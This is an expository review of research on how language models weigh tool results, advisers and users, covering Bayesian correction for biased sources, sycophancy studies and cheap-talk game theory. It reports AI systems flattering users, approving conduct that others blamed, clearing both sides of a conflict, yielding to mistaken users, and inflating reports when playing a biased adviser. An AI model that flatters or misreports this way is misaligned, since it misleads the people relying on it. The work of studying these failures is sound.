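It is reasonable, and consistent with Bayes' rule, to accept a plausible number more readily than an implausible one. But if the assistant knows that a tool tends to make the same mistakes as it does, then e is large for those mistakes and the tool's agreement is weak evidence. This is often true of AI agents that check one another's work, because Kohli and Hossain and colleagues found that different models' errors are strongly correlated. If two agents are equally accurate, but one fails on the same problems as the assistant, that one is much more dangerous to rely on.

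A source's value also depends on how good the model is without it. On problems that models almost never solved alone, a wrong number close to the truth raised their accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems where they were right 76% of the time, the same kind of report lowered their accuracy to 22%. If G is a model's accuracy alone, P₊ its accuracy after a correct report and P₋ its accuracy after a wrong one, consulting the source helps only if

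r > (G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋)

For a model with a G of 76% and a P₋ of 22%, the threshold is 71% if correct reports raise its accuracy to 98%. A tool that is right 70% of the time would make this model slightly less accurate, but it would help a weaker model.

Size does not reliably predict how a model treats its sources. In arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B was more selective about tool results than Llama-3.1-70B, which is the same size. On word problems, the newer model adopted the number it was shown in about a third of trials, but on logic puzzles it adopted almost every invalid solution. A developer therefore can't assume that a model careful with one kind of source or task will be careful with another.

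Kawada and Kellis's results on repeated reports are more encouraging than Schuster and colleagues'. When a tool sent exactly the same message twice, most models largely ignored the second one. Two different messages with the same answer had more effect than one, but less than twice as much. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, which may explain why repetition mattered much more in Schuster and colleagues' study.

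### Accepting answers that the model can reject

An assistant can sometimes check a report without knowing anything about its source. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles in which a solver has to set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions.

In one set of trials, the models judged proposed puzzle solutions that broke at least one condition. When they could write out their working, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of these solutions, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. In separate trials, the models had to solve the puzzles themselves and received the same proposals from a tool or user. They adopted 93–100% of the solutions they had rejected as judges, including all of them in the case of Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every invalid solution.

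The high rejection rates could be misleading, because a model that calls everything invalid would also reject every bad solution. But in another test, of individual conditions, eleven models scored 67–100%, where guessing would give 50%. Most of them could therefore check at least part of a solution, yet this ability had almost no effect on their answers.

Longer reasoning may help. On physics and biology problems, the models could use up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) to reason before answering, but ten of the twelve typically used 33 or fewer. Gemma-4-31B, which used more, adopted wrong answers 93% of the time when it had to answer immediately, 45% when its reasoning was short, and 21% when its reasoning was long. Assistants that reason at length by default may therefore do better than most of the models in this study.

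Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap in larger commercial models. They built workplace chats in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source, an analyst, sometimes backed a claim with impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03% based on 2,400 customers. A sample of that size would normally give an interval about 3.5 percentage points wide, not 0.06.

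When the models reviewed this claim alone, all six identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. They identified an implausibly high correlation in a public health example less consistently (20–97%), and rarely noticed an impossible significance level in a marketing example (0–23%). The models also criticised every valid claim in these reviews, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that named the actual flaw.

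Within a chat, the flaw made little difference. The table shows how far each model's estimate moved from the other sources' average towards the analyst's figure when nobody else in the chat agreed with the analyst. A score of 0 means the model ignored the analyst, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure.

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
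| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 |

A sensible description of the analyst's method gave the claim some influence on the models. Adding valid statistics increased that influence, and adding impossible ones increased it about 74% as much, though they should not have increased it at all. A description full of technical jargon from an unrelated field, however, had hardly more effect than a bare claim.

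Sometimes a model noticed the problem but still gave an estimate close to the analyst's. In one chat, the other sources put customer retention at about 82%, and the analyst put it at 49%. Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's narrow interval "suspicious" in its reasoning but still estimated 52–55%, more than four fifths of the way to the analyst's figure. Across the customer retention chats, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the impossible interval only 12–29% of the time.

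Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical flaws to look for. The checklist lowered Opus 4.5's trust score by 0.39 for impossible statistics, but also by 0.18 for valid ones. It raised Qwen's and OLMo's trust in both kinds. The researchers describe the effect of such prompts as blanket scepticism. That description seems too harsh for GPT-5.4, whose score fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones.

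The two studies suggest different explanations for why models do not use what they can detect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the information was present but unused. Kawada and Kellis could tell from the model's internal activity whether a proposed number had the right last digit, but altering that activity did not change the answer. Pradhan and Goley found a signal of impossible statistics inside Qwen and OLMo when the models read a claim alone, but their method did little better than chance in the four-source chats. They can't rule out that the signal was present there in a form their method missed.

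### Learning from verified results

The models in these experiments had at most a short description of a source's reliability. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues found early evidence that a model can learn reliability from examples. They trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on texts in which two invented news outlets disagreed about what 60 invented chatbots do. For 40 of the chatbots, the texts also included an unattributed description that agreed with one of the outlets. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

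When one outlet was accurate for 75% of the 40 chatbots, the model gave that outlet's answer 92% of the time, and at 90% accuracy it did so every time. When two outlets were equally reliable, it followed the first 60% of the time. The model only had to recall a description, and it learned the outlets' reliability during training, whereas an assistant usually encounters its sources after training.

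In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) give a model the history of its earlier interactions with other agents. The model builds a profile of each agent from this history, then uses the profiles to answer a new question. With additional training, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 outperformed a 30-billion-parameter version that did not see the history. Small models may therefore weigh sources poorly partly because they lack a usable record of how those sources behaved in the past.

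In *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026), a central model can consult six other language models as advisers, and a memory outside the conversation records whether their answers were right (+1) or wrong (−1). The memory uses these results to predict how reliable an adviser will be on the next question, based on the type of question and the adviser's answer.

The calculation is easiest to follow for one adviser if the question and the content of the answer play no role. If the prior has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, the adviser's score after n verified answers is

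score = (right answers − wrong answers) / (n + 1)

This is the same shrinkage as in the estimate of the user's bias, with a prior that counts as one extra case. The memory converts the score into a probability that the next answer is right, and allows for the uncertainty that remains:

| Verified answers so far | Score | Probability that the next answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
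| Right | 0.50 | 66% |
| Right, right | 0.67 | 72% |
| Right, right, wrong | 0.25 | 59% |

Each new result moves the score by a smaller fraction of the remaining distance (a half, then a third, then a quarter), so a score based on a long record changes slowly.

The system uses these probabilities to adjust the central model's attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each part of a text influences the next word. It leaves attention to the most reliable adviser unchanged and multiplies attention to every other adviser by

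(adviser's probability / best adviser's probability)^γ

where γ sets how strict the system is. With a γ of 1, an adviser at 59% gets a factor of 0.82 if the best one is at 72%.

This step only compares advisers with one another, so the best of six bad advisers would still have full influence. The system therefore also decides whether the central model should consult anyone. Let T be the probability that the best adviser is right, κ the central model's estimated accuracy alone, ρ its accuracy when it has trustworthy advice, and δ the accuracy it loses through bad advice. The expected accuracy with advice is

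T × ρ + (1 − T) × (κ − δ)

and the model consults the advisers if this is at least κ. The memory estimates κ from the central model's own verified answers, and ρ and δ from earlier consultations. Suppose ρ is 85%, δ is 20 percentage points and the best adviser has a T of 72%. A central model with a κ of 65% can expect about 74% with advice, so it should consult. One with a κ of 80% can expect only 78%, so it should answer alone. As in Kawada and Kellis's threshold, a stronger model needs better advisers.

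Feng and colleagues tested the system on nine sets of questions and replaced a growing share of the advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones. These are the results for two central models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, on the harder sets, which covered science, general knowledge and reasoning:

| Accuracy by share of misleading answers | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B alone | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
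| Qwen3-14B with advisers, no memory | 69.8% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-14B with BaRe-Mem | 76.1% | 72.8% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| Phi-4 alone | 63.4% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Phi-4 with advisers, no memory | 65.8% | 62.4% | 57.9% | 52.5% | 48.3% |
| Phi-4 with BaRe-Mem | 71.2% | 68.5% | 66.8% | 65.3% | 65.0% |

Without the memory, advice lowered accuracy overall once a quarter of it was misleading, but with the memory, both models remained more accurate than they were unaided throughout. Qwen3-14B consulted its advisers on 90% of questions when none of the answers had been replaced, and on 21% when nearly all the advice was wrong. A version that weighted the advisers but always consulted them eventually did worse than the central model alone.

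Bad advice mattered less on the easier sets, which covered mathematics, programming and reading. Qwen3-14B scored 72.9% alone and between 74.5% and 77.7% with BaRe-Mem, depending on how much of the advice was misleading.

The memory needs few verified answers, since checking about 170 questions, less than 1% of the total, produced a clear improvement. The attention adjustment also requires access to the central model's internals, so developers who use a commercial model over the internet could not normally apply it. Choosing between consulting and answering alone could still be useful to them, but they would need a substitute for the model's internal representations to estimate reliability.

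BaRe-Mem gives less weight to unreliable advisers but does not correct for their errors. If an adviser is always wrong, the system learns to ignore its answers but not to infer anything from them. This loses little information on multiple-choice questions, where a wrong answer rules out only one option. It would lose more with the user's time estimates. A memory that recorded only whether each estimate was right would show that she is usually wrong, but not that her tasks take three days longer than she says.

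The memory would also handle the security scanner poorly, because the scanner's "unsafe" labels deserve far more trust than its "safe" ones. The memory tracks how reliable each adviser is on different kinds of questions and how reliable different kinds of answers are in general, but not whether a particular adviser's reliability depends on which answer it gives.

### Whether models correct a constant offset

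No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model will learn a constant offset from a tool's past readings and subtract it from the next one. The closest studies test whether models notice errors at all. *Tools Fail* (2024) gave models a broken calculator, and they often copied its wrong results and made up a justification. Accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with using no tool. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 did better when the calculator reversed the sign of the answer. That error is systematic, but it is easy to spot in a single result.

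Newer models are better at finding such faults. In *DISCERN* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific data with planted defects, every model handled the scale errors perfectly. But those agents had to find a fault in the data they were given, while an assistant with a biased informant has to learn the fault from earlier cases, and the new report may look normal.

A simple test could show whether a model corrects for a source's bias or only discounts the source. Researchers could give the model eight past readings from a thermometer, each about three degrees too low, alongside the true temperatures. The thermometer now shows 10 degrees, and the weather forecast is 11. A model that discounts the thermometer will answer between 10 and 11, while one that corrects it will answer more than 11. Researchers could then shorten the record to see whether the model makes a smaller correction, or scatter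 the errors in both directions to see whether it stops correcting. They would also need to compare models that receive a hint to check the record with models that do not, because a model that can correct the reading when prompted may still copy it otherwise.

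## When the biased informant is the user

Unlike a thermometer, which supplies only a reading, a user supplies most of the facts, judges the answer and is often the assistant's only source. The user with the ten-day task describes the work, says whether the plan looks sensible and later reports when she finished. If she is optimistic, all of these reports may be wrong in the same direction, and nothing in the conversation contradicts them.

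Unlike a tool or a document, a user also judges the assistant's answers. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. This can lead to sycophancy, in which the assistant goes along with what the user says about a fact, such as the date of a battle, or about her own conduct, where there is seldom anything to look up.

### One-sided accounts

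Suppose a user asks who is to blame for a long quarrel with her flatmate, and describes three incidents in which the flatmate behaved badly. All three may have happened exactly as she says, so checking her statements would give her a track record of accuracy. Her bias, called selective reporting, lies in which incidents she mentions.

The assistant should therefore ask how likely the user was to give this account if the flatmate were mainly to blame, and how likely if she herself were. This is a different question from how likely the incidents were. Suppose the quarrel consists of six incidents. If the flatmate is mainly to blame, each incident has a two-thirds chance of showing the flatmate in the wrong and a one-third chance of showing the user in the wrong. If the user is mainly to blame, these chances are reversed. The assistant starts with even odds on who is mainly to blame.

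If she had picked her three incidents at random, each would have a likelihood ratio of 2 against the flatmate. Together they would give a ratio of 8, and the probability that the flatmate is mainly to blame would be 89%. But if she picks incidents that favour her whenever she can, she would give the same account as long as at least three of the six incidents went against the flatmate. The chance of that is 90% if the flatmate is mainly to blame and 32% if she herself is. The likelihood ratio is then only 2.8, and the probability that the flatmate is mainly to blame is 74%.

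Her account is even weaker evidence when she has a longer history to choose from. With ten incidents, the chance that at least three favour her is 99.7% if the flatmate is mainly to blame and 70% if she is. The probability that the flatmate is mainly to blame is then 59%, so her list of grievances is very weak evidence.

An assistant should not apply this model mechanically, because doing so would penalise candour. Suppose that two of her three incidents count against the flatmate and the third shows her in the wrong. If she always picks favourable incidents first, she must have run out after two, which lowers the probability that the flatmate is mainly to blame to 20%. But her admission also suggests that she isn't picking favourable incidents first. If she picked all three at random, the probability would be 67%.

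The assistant can learn more by asking what the flatmate would say, or whether there were times when the user was at fault. If she answers honestly about the other three incidents, the result is one of these:

| The other three incidents | Chance of this answer | Probability that the flatmate is mainly to blame |
|---|---|---|
| All three against the user | 36% | 50% |
| Two against the user, one against the flatmate | 34% | 80% |
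| One against the user, two against the flatmate | 23% | 94% |
| All three against the flatmate | 7% | 98% |

The question helps because she is no longer picking incidents for being favourable. But she is still the only witness, and the flatmate may resent things she never noticed. If she says only that the flatmate would "make something up", the assistant should keep its estimate near 74%.

### How often models take the user's side

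*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models approve of what users have done or plan to do. The study compared the models with human advisers on general requests for advice. It also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, selecting only posts where the community had blamed the poster. The remaining prompts were statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts.

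| Messages | Approval by models | Approval by people |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | about 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose authors readers had blamed | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful acts | 47% | not given |

The paper's main finding is that models approved "49% more often than humans". This appears to mean percentage points, although the researchers do not say so outright. Their chart for general advice shows each model's difference from the human rate of 39%, and the average difference is 48. A relative increase of 48% would have put the models at only 58%. For the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero, so a relative increase could not be calculated. The three figures, 48, 51 and 47, also average about 49.

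The percentages for general advice and harmful acts cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The median model gave such a reply to only 885 of the 3,027 general advice requests, so 87% is not the share of all its replies. The human rate of zero on the Reddit posts results from how the researchers chose the posts. The models are also old. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same name, date the tests to March–August 2025 and list models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

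### The same conflict from both sides

A model that clears someone whom Reddit blames may be flattering the user, or it may have more lenient standards than Reddit. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by giving models both sides of the same conflict. They took 1,591 posts in which Reddit had judged the poster not to be at fault and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other party's point of view. A model with consistent standards, strict or lenient, should normally clear only one of the two parties. In 48% of conflicts, on average, the 11 models tested told both parties they were not in the wrong.

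Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 conflicts. They used both the consumer apps and the interfaces through which developers connect their own software to a model. These are the shares of conflicts in which the model cleared both parties:

| Model | Consumer app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
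| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

Most research on sycophancy uses developer interfaces, so it would have understated how much sycophancy ordinary users encounter with three of these four models. Klem and Peters could not tell which features of the apps caused the difference.

Flattery may not explain every double verdict, because users also report selectively. If the six incidents in the flatmates' quarrel split evenly, each flatmate can describe three that favour them. A model that takes accounts at face value will give each flatmate an 89% chance of being in the right. Even an assistant that allows for selection will give each 74%, because it has only that flatmate's account. Some double verdicts are therefore unavoidable when a model must answer at once, as in these tests, which allowed only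 a one-word verdict. In an ordinary conversation, an assistant can ask for the other side first.

*ELEPHANT* also tested rewriting users' messages in the third person, so that the model would not know which party was asking. This and the paper's other remedies had mixed results. A third-person account may make the model less likely to flatter the user, but it still contains only the facts she chose.

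### How approval affects people's decisions

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test the effects of such approval. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written a Reddit post and that readers had blamed them for the behaviour it described. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds.

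Participants who received approval rated themselves as more clearly in the right than those who received disapproval, by 43–62% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, by 21–28% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain these differences. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but the reply influenced them just as much.

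All of these figures compare approval with disapproval. In the experiment on real conflicts, Cheng and colleagues instructed one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Both models followed these instructions regardless of who was at fault, so the disapproving model was just as biased. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, partly because users often took neutral replies as approval. Their experiments therefore cannot show whether people would have judged their own conflicts better without the AI.

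In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included a group that received no advice. They gave each of 1,500 participants ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or how to forecast the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided without a chat, after chatting with an ordinary AI model, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

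The ordinary model was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and it flattered users in all 30 tasks. Yet chatting with it narrowed the gap between participants who started out on opposite sides by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. The gap narrowed significantly in ten tasks and widened significantly in one. If sycophantic advice strengthens people's leanings, the gap should have widened, and 82.3% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected it to.

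The likely reason is that a biased selection of arguments can still include some the user had not thought of. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary model made participants slightly more accurate. The more sycophantic model narrowed the gap between participants less than the ordinary model did, but it still did not push them further apart than no advice at all.

The two papers are compatible. Cheng and colleagues show that an approving adviser leaves people surer of themselves than a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann show that a sycophantic adviser can be better than no adviser. The kind of problem may also matter. Conlon and Schwardmann's chats apparently began with standardised messages about the task, so the model did not depend on the user's choice of facts. In a personal conflict, a model has no independent description to draw counterarguments from.

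The papers also report different user preferences. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated approving replies as higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use the model again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may prefer approval to disapproval but not want ever more of it.

Longer use of a sycophantic AI could also weaken a user's preference for advice from friends and family. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, some of whom discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI and others with a neutral one. Participants generally preferred advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group. The difference is small,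 but friends and relatives often know the other party to a conflict, so a user who turns to them less often will hear less of the other side.

### Flattery or a claim with too much weight

Models usefully revise their answers when a conversation brings in new information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) suggests that models may be sycophantic about facts because they give a user's unsupported claim too much weight as evidence, rather than because they wish to please.

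The researchers tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They then added a statement in favour of a plausible wrong option and varied who made it. The user influenced the models more than a neutral third party did, but an apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, influenced them far more than the user did. When the user and such a source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually followed the source.

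In another test, the prompt gave the source's past accuracy as a percentage. The models adopted the source's answer more often when the percentage was higher, whereas the small models in Guo and colleagues' experiment barely distinguished good predictors from bad ones. Shapira and colleagues did not test whether the increase was as large as Bayes' rule requires.

If models agree with a user to please her, they should agree less when she can't see the answer. The researchers told the models either that the user would see their answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same influence in both cases, which is evidence against the idea that models adjust their answers to whoever will see them. The result doesn't show where the tendency to agree came from, since training on users' ratings could have taught models to agree even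 when no user is present.

Shapira and colleagues also found that models less easily swayed by users were less easily swayed by better sources too. Half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct and would have fixed a mistake by the model.

| Share of suggestions adopted | From the user | From a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

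Sonnet 5 accepted too much from users, but it distinguished more between users and credible sources than Opus 5 did, with a gap of 20 percentage points compared with 6. Opus 5 accepted less from users, but it also rejected most suggestions from credible sources, including ones that would have corrected it. A test that measured only agreement with users would rank Opus 5 well ahead.

Attempts to reduce sycophancy also made models less responsive to credible sources. Instructions not to defer to the user had this effect even though they mentioned only the user. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported agreement with users' false claims, and set them to zero. The models agreed less and kept most of their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts and reference works. About a third of these weights were also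 among the 1,000 that the researchers identified as supporting trust in reliable sources.

These results concern sycophancy about facts. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism makes models approve of users' conduct, so a remedy for one kind of sycophancy may not work for the other.

### Yielding to users who are right

A model's rate of agreement with a user is hard to interpret without knowing how often the user was right. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested seven models on questions the models consistently answered correctly and on questions they consistently got wrong. A simulated user disputed every answer and proposed another, which was wrong for the first group of questions and right for the second.

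The researchers were measuring epistemic vigilance, which means checking who is speaking and whether what they say is plausible before accepting it. They used a formula from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well someone tells two cases apart from how readily they say yes:

discrimination = z(share of right users it yields to) − z(share of wrong users it yields to)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A model that yields to 80% of users who are right and 20% of users who are wrong scores 1.7. A model that yields to 50% and 5% respectively scores 1.6, so it is almost as good at telling right users from wrong ones. A model that yields to 95% and 80% scores only 0.8, although it accepts more valid corrections than the other two.

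GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro scored best, between 1.5 and 1.8, and gave in to a mistaken user at most 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9 and gave in to mistaken users in 53–97% of conversations, depending on the model and the kind of pressure. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong. The scores do not prove that a model recognises a valid correction, because the two groups contained different questions and a model may be less confident in its wrong answers.

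More forceful wording had little effect, and it made the two GPT-6 models less likely to yield. A citation was more effective. When the user named a textbook the model could not consult, five of the seven models yielded more readily, and four became worse at distinguishing users who were right from users who were wrong.

The researchers also told three models to change an answer only if a fresh check or verifiable evidence supported the change. When users claimed authority, this instruction reduced Llama's concessions to mistaken users from 97% to 11%, and its concessions to correct users from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna also conceded less to both groups, but it did not get better at telling them apart. The smallest Ministral model hardly changed.

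Models did better when they had something they could check. In a separate experiment, they worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account only after the system confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never broke this rule, including Llama, which had given in to almost every mistaken user on the questions.

### What the user's record should change

Neither Shapira and colleagues nor Basta and colleagues gave the models a record of a particular user's past objections. An assistant could use such a record to decide when to yield. Instead of relying on a general level of agreeableness, it could estimate how often the user objects on each subject when the assistant is wrong and how often she objects when it is right.

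Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that a spreadsheet formula is correct, and the user says it is wrong. In the past, she has objected to 60% of the assistant's faulty formulas and 10% of its correct ones. Her objection is therefore six times as likely if the formula is wrong, which lowers the assistant's confidence in it to 40%, so the assistant should look for an error.

Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that a plan leaves the user a realistic amount of time, and she says it is too long. She has objected to 60% of the plans that really were too long, but also to 50% of those that were not. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so the assistant's confidence falls only to 77%. The assistant would shorten a sound plan if it always deferred to her, but training it to resist users in general would make it keep a faulty formula.

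The assistant will rarely have such rates for personal conflicts, because nobody establishes who was right. In those cases it has to rely on what it knows about one-sided accounts in general and ask for the rest of the story.

For the task the user estimated at ten days, the assistant has a better record and had planned 13.1 days. If she replies that ten is enough, she is repeating an estimate that the plan already includes, so the figure should stay about the same however often or firmly she says it. She may still schedule ten days, because that is her choice. If she adds that her manager has already approved the work, that is a new fact, and the assistant can shorten its forecast if reviews caused some of her past delays. If she says that 13 days is too short, she is going against her usual bias, and the assistant should readily add time.

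## Sources that adapt to how they are weighed

Some informants gain when an assistant believes a false report, and they can change what they say once they work out how the assistant adjusts their reports. By contrast, an assistant's corrections don't affect a faulty thermometer's later readings, and they probably won't affect what an optimistic user says either.

Suppose a consultant bills by the day and would like each client to book three days more than the job needs. He doesn't want much more than that, because a client who sees him sitting idle won't hire him again. At first he quotes three days too many. Then a client's assistant finds the bias in his record and subtracts it, and he notices:

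| Job | Days he adds | Days the assistant subtracts | Extra days booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The correction grows with every job, but the client still books three days too many. The correction formula relies on a bias staying the same while the record builds up, but this bias changes as soon as the assistant corrects for it.

### Why exact figures break down

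Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much a biased source can tell a listener when both know about the bias. They studied cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener can't verify. In their standard example, the truth is a number equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to choose an action that matches the truth, and the source wants that action to match the truth plus a bias b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the listener's action and the action that side wants.

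The consultant's three-day bias is 1/20 of the 0-to-60-day scale. He can't credibly give exact figures, because he would pad any figure the assistant would believe. But he can credibly say which of a few broad ranges the job falls into. Claiming the next range up would raise the booking by far more than three days, so he usually has no reason to exaggerate.

The boundaries between the ranges have to be in the right places. An assistant that hears only a range books its midpoint. If a job falls exactly on a boundary, the consultant must be equally happy with the midpoints on either side, or he would misreport jobs close to it. He wants three days more than the boundary, so that point has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. This works only if each range is 4b longer than the one below it, which here is 12 days. Three ranges of 8, 20 and 32 days fill the scale:

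| What the consultant says | Days the assistant books |
|---|---|
| Up to 8 days | 4 |
| 8 to 28 days | 18 |
| 28 to 60 days | 44 |

For a job of exactly 8 days he would like 11, and both 4 and 18 are seven days away from that. Four ranges would need at least 12 + 24 + 36 = 72 days, which is more than the scale has, so three is the maximum. Utgoff (2005), in *Credible Signaling in the “Letter of Recommendation” Game*, derives the general condition, which is that N ranges fit only if

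2N(N − 1)b < 1

With a bias of 1/4, or 15 days, each range would have to be 60 days longer than the last. Not even two ranges would fit, so the consultant can convey nothing.

With three ranges, the assistant's typical miss is 7.6 days, compared with 17.3 days if it heard nothing. The conflict of interest is only three days, but the assistant loses much more than that in precision, mostly on large jobs. The consultant doesn't gain either, because the bookings are right on average. Three ranges are the best case, and the two sides could also settle on fewer, or the assistant could ignore him altogether. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that such ranges exist, so the theorem still holds.

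### Inflated figures

Real quotes are usually exact numbers, and often inflated ones. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, explain this by assuming that some listeners believe whatever they hear. Their main example is a stock analyst who addresses a whole market and cares about its average response. If a share α of the listeners is credulous and there is no upper limit on what the source can claim, the source reports

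truth + b / α

The consultant wants his clients to book an average of three days too many. If a quarter of them are credulous, he adds 12 days to every quote. The experienced clients know this and subtract 12, while the credulous ones book 12 days too many, which averages to three days across all clients. If only one client in ten is credulous, he has to add 30 days to get the same average, so he deceives each credulous client more when there are fewer of them.

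The model also covers listeners who are only partly credulous and discount every report by their own rule. If they subtract c days, the source's best report becomes truth + b / α + c, which cancels the subtraction. An assistant that always subtracts the same amount is such a listener. If every client used it, α would be 1, and they would all book b days too many, as if the assistant had subtracted nothing.

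How well a correction works therefore depends on how much of the source's audience the assistant represents. If the assistant is one client among thousands, it can subtract the 12 days it finds in the record, because the consultant has no reason to change his quotes for one client. A widely used assistant that applies the same rule for everybody gives sources a much stronger reason to learn the rule and add back what it subtracts.

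Correcting for inflation can fail when a scale has a maximum. A seller whose product deserves four stars and one whose product deserves five may both claim five, and no correction can then separate them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) finds that some sources always bunch at the highest claims, however costly it is to lie.

Sources do limit their exaggeration, though, when it harms them. Kartik and colleagues work through a case in which a source loses k times the square of its exaggeration, perhaps through legal penalties or a bad conscience. The exaggeration then never exceeds b / k, where b is the source's bias. If the consultant's bias is three days and k is 3, the consultant adds at most one day, and a listener who knows b and k can recover the truth.

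### Language models as biased advisers

A language model may itself be the source with an interest, for example when it answers questions on behalf of a shop. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) had eight models play the source in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw the true number, its own bias and the payoff rule, then sent one message. The experiment used five bias levels and five prompts and produced 39,569 messages.

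Three of the prompts either stated the rules neutrally, told the model to maximise its payoff or stressed honesty. Under all three, the models generally reported the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The table compares how much the messages revealed, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), with the most that the theory allows:

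| Bias | Ranges in theory | Information in theory | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

These averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. The models gained nothing by adding a constant offset, which is an especially easy bias to remove. A listener with a record of past messages could subtract it and lose almost nothing.

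The fourth prompt included the number of ranges the theory allows. The researchers had to correct their first result for this prompt because their software took the first number in each message as the estimate, so it read "Interval 7" as the value 7. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the exact seven-range solution in 80% of its messages, but the software scored it as using two ranges and revealing 0.17. The corrected figures are six ranges and 0.54, almost exactly what the theory prescribes. The researchers also checked the wording of the messages directly and found that the four newer reasoning models named a correct range in 20–99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the four older models practically never did.

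The newer models may have recalled a textbook formula and filled in the number they were given. The fifth prompt tested this by naming an impossible number of ranges. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the correct ranges anyway in 9–35% of its messages, but no other model did so in more than 2%.

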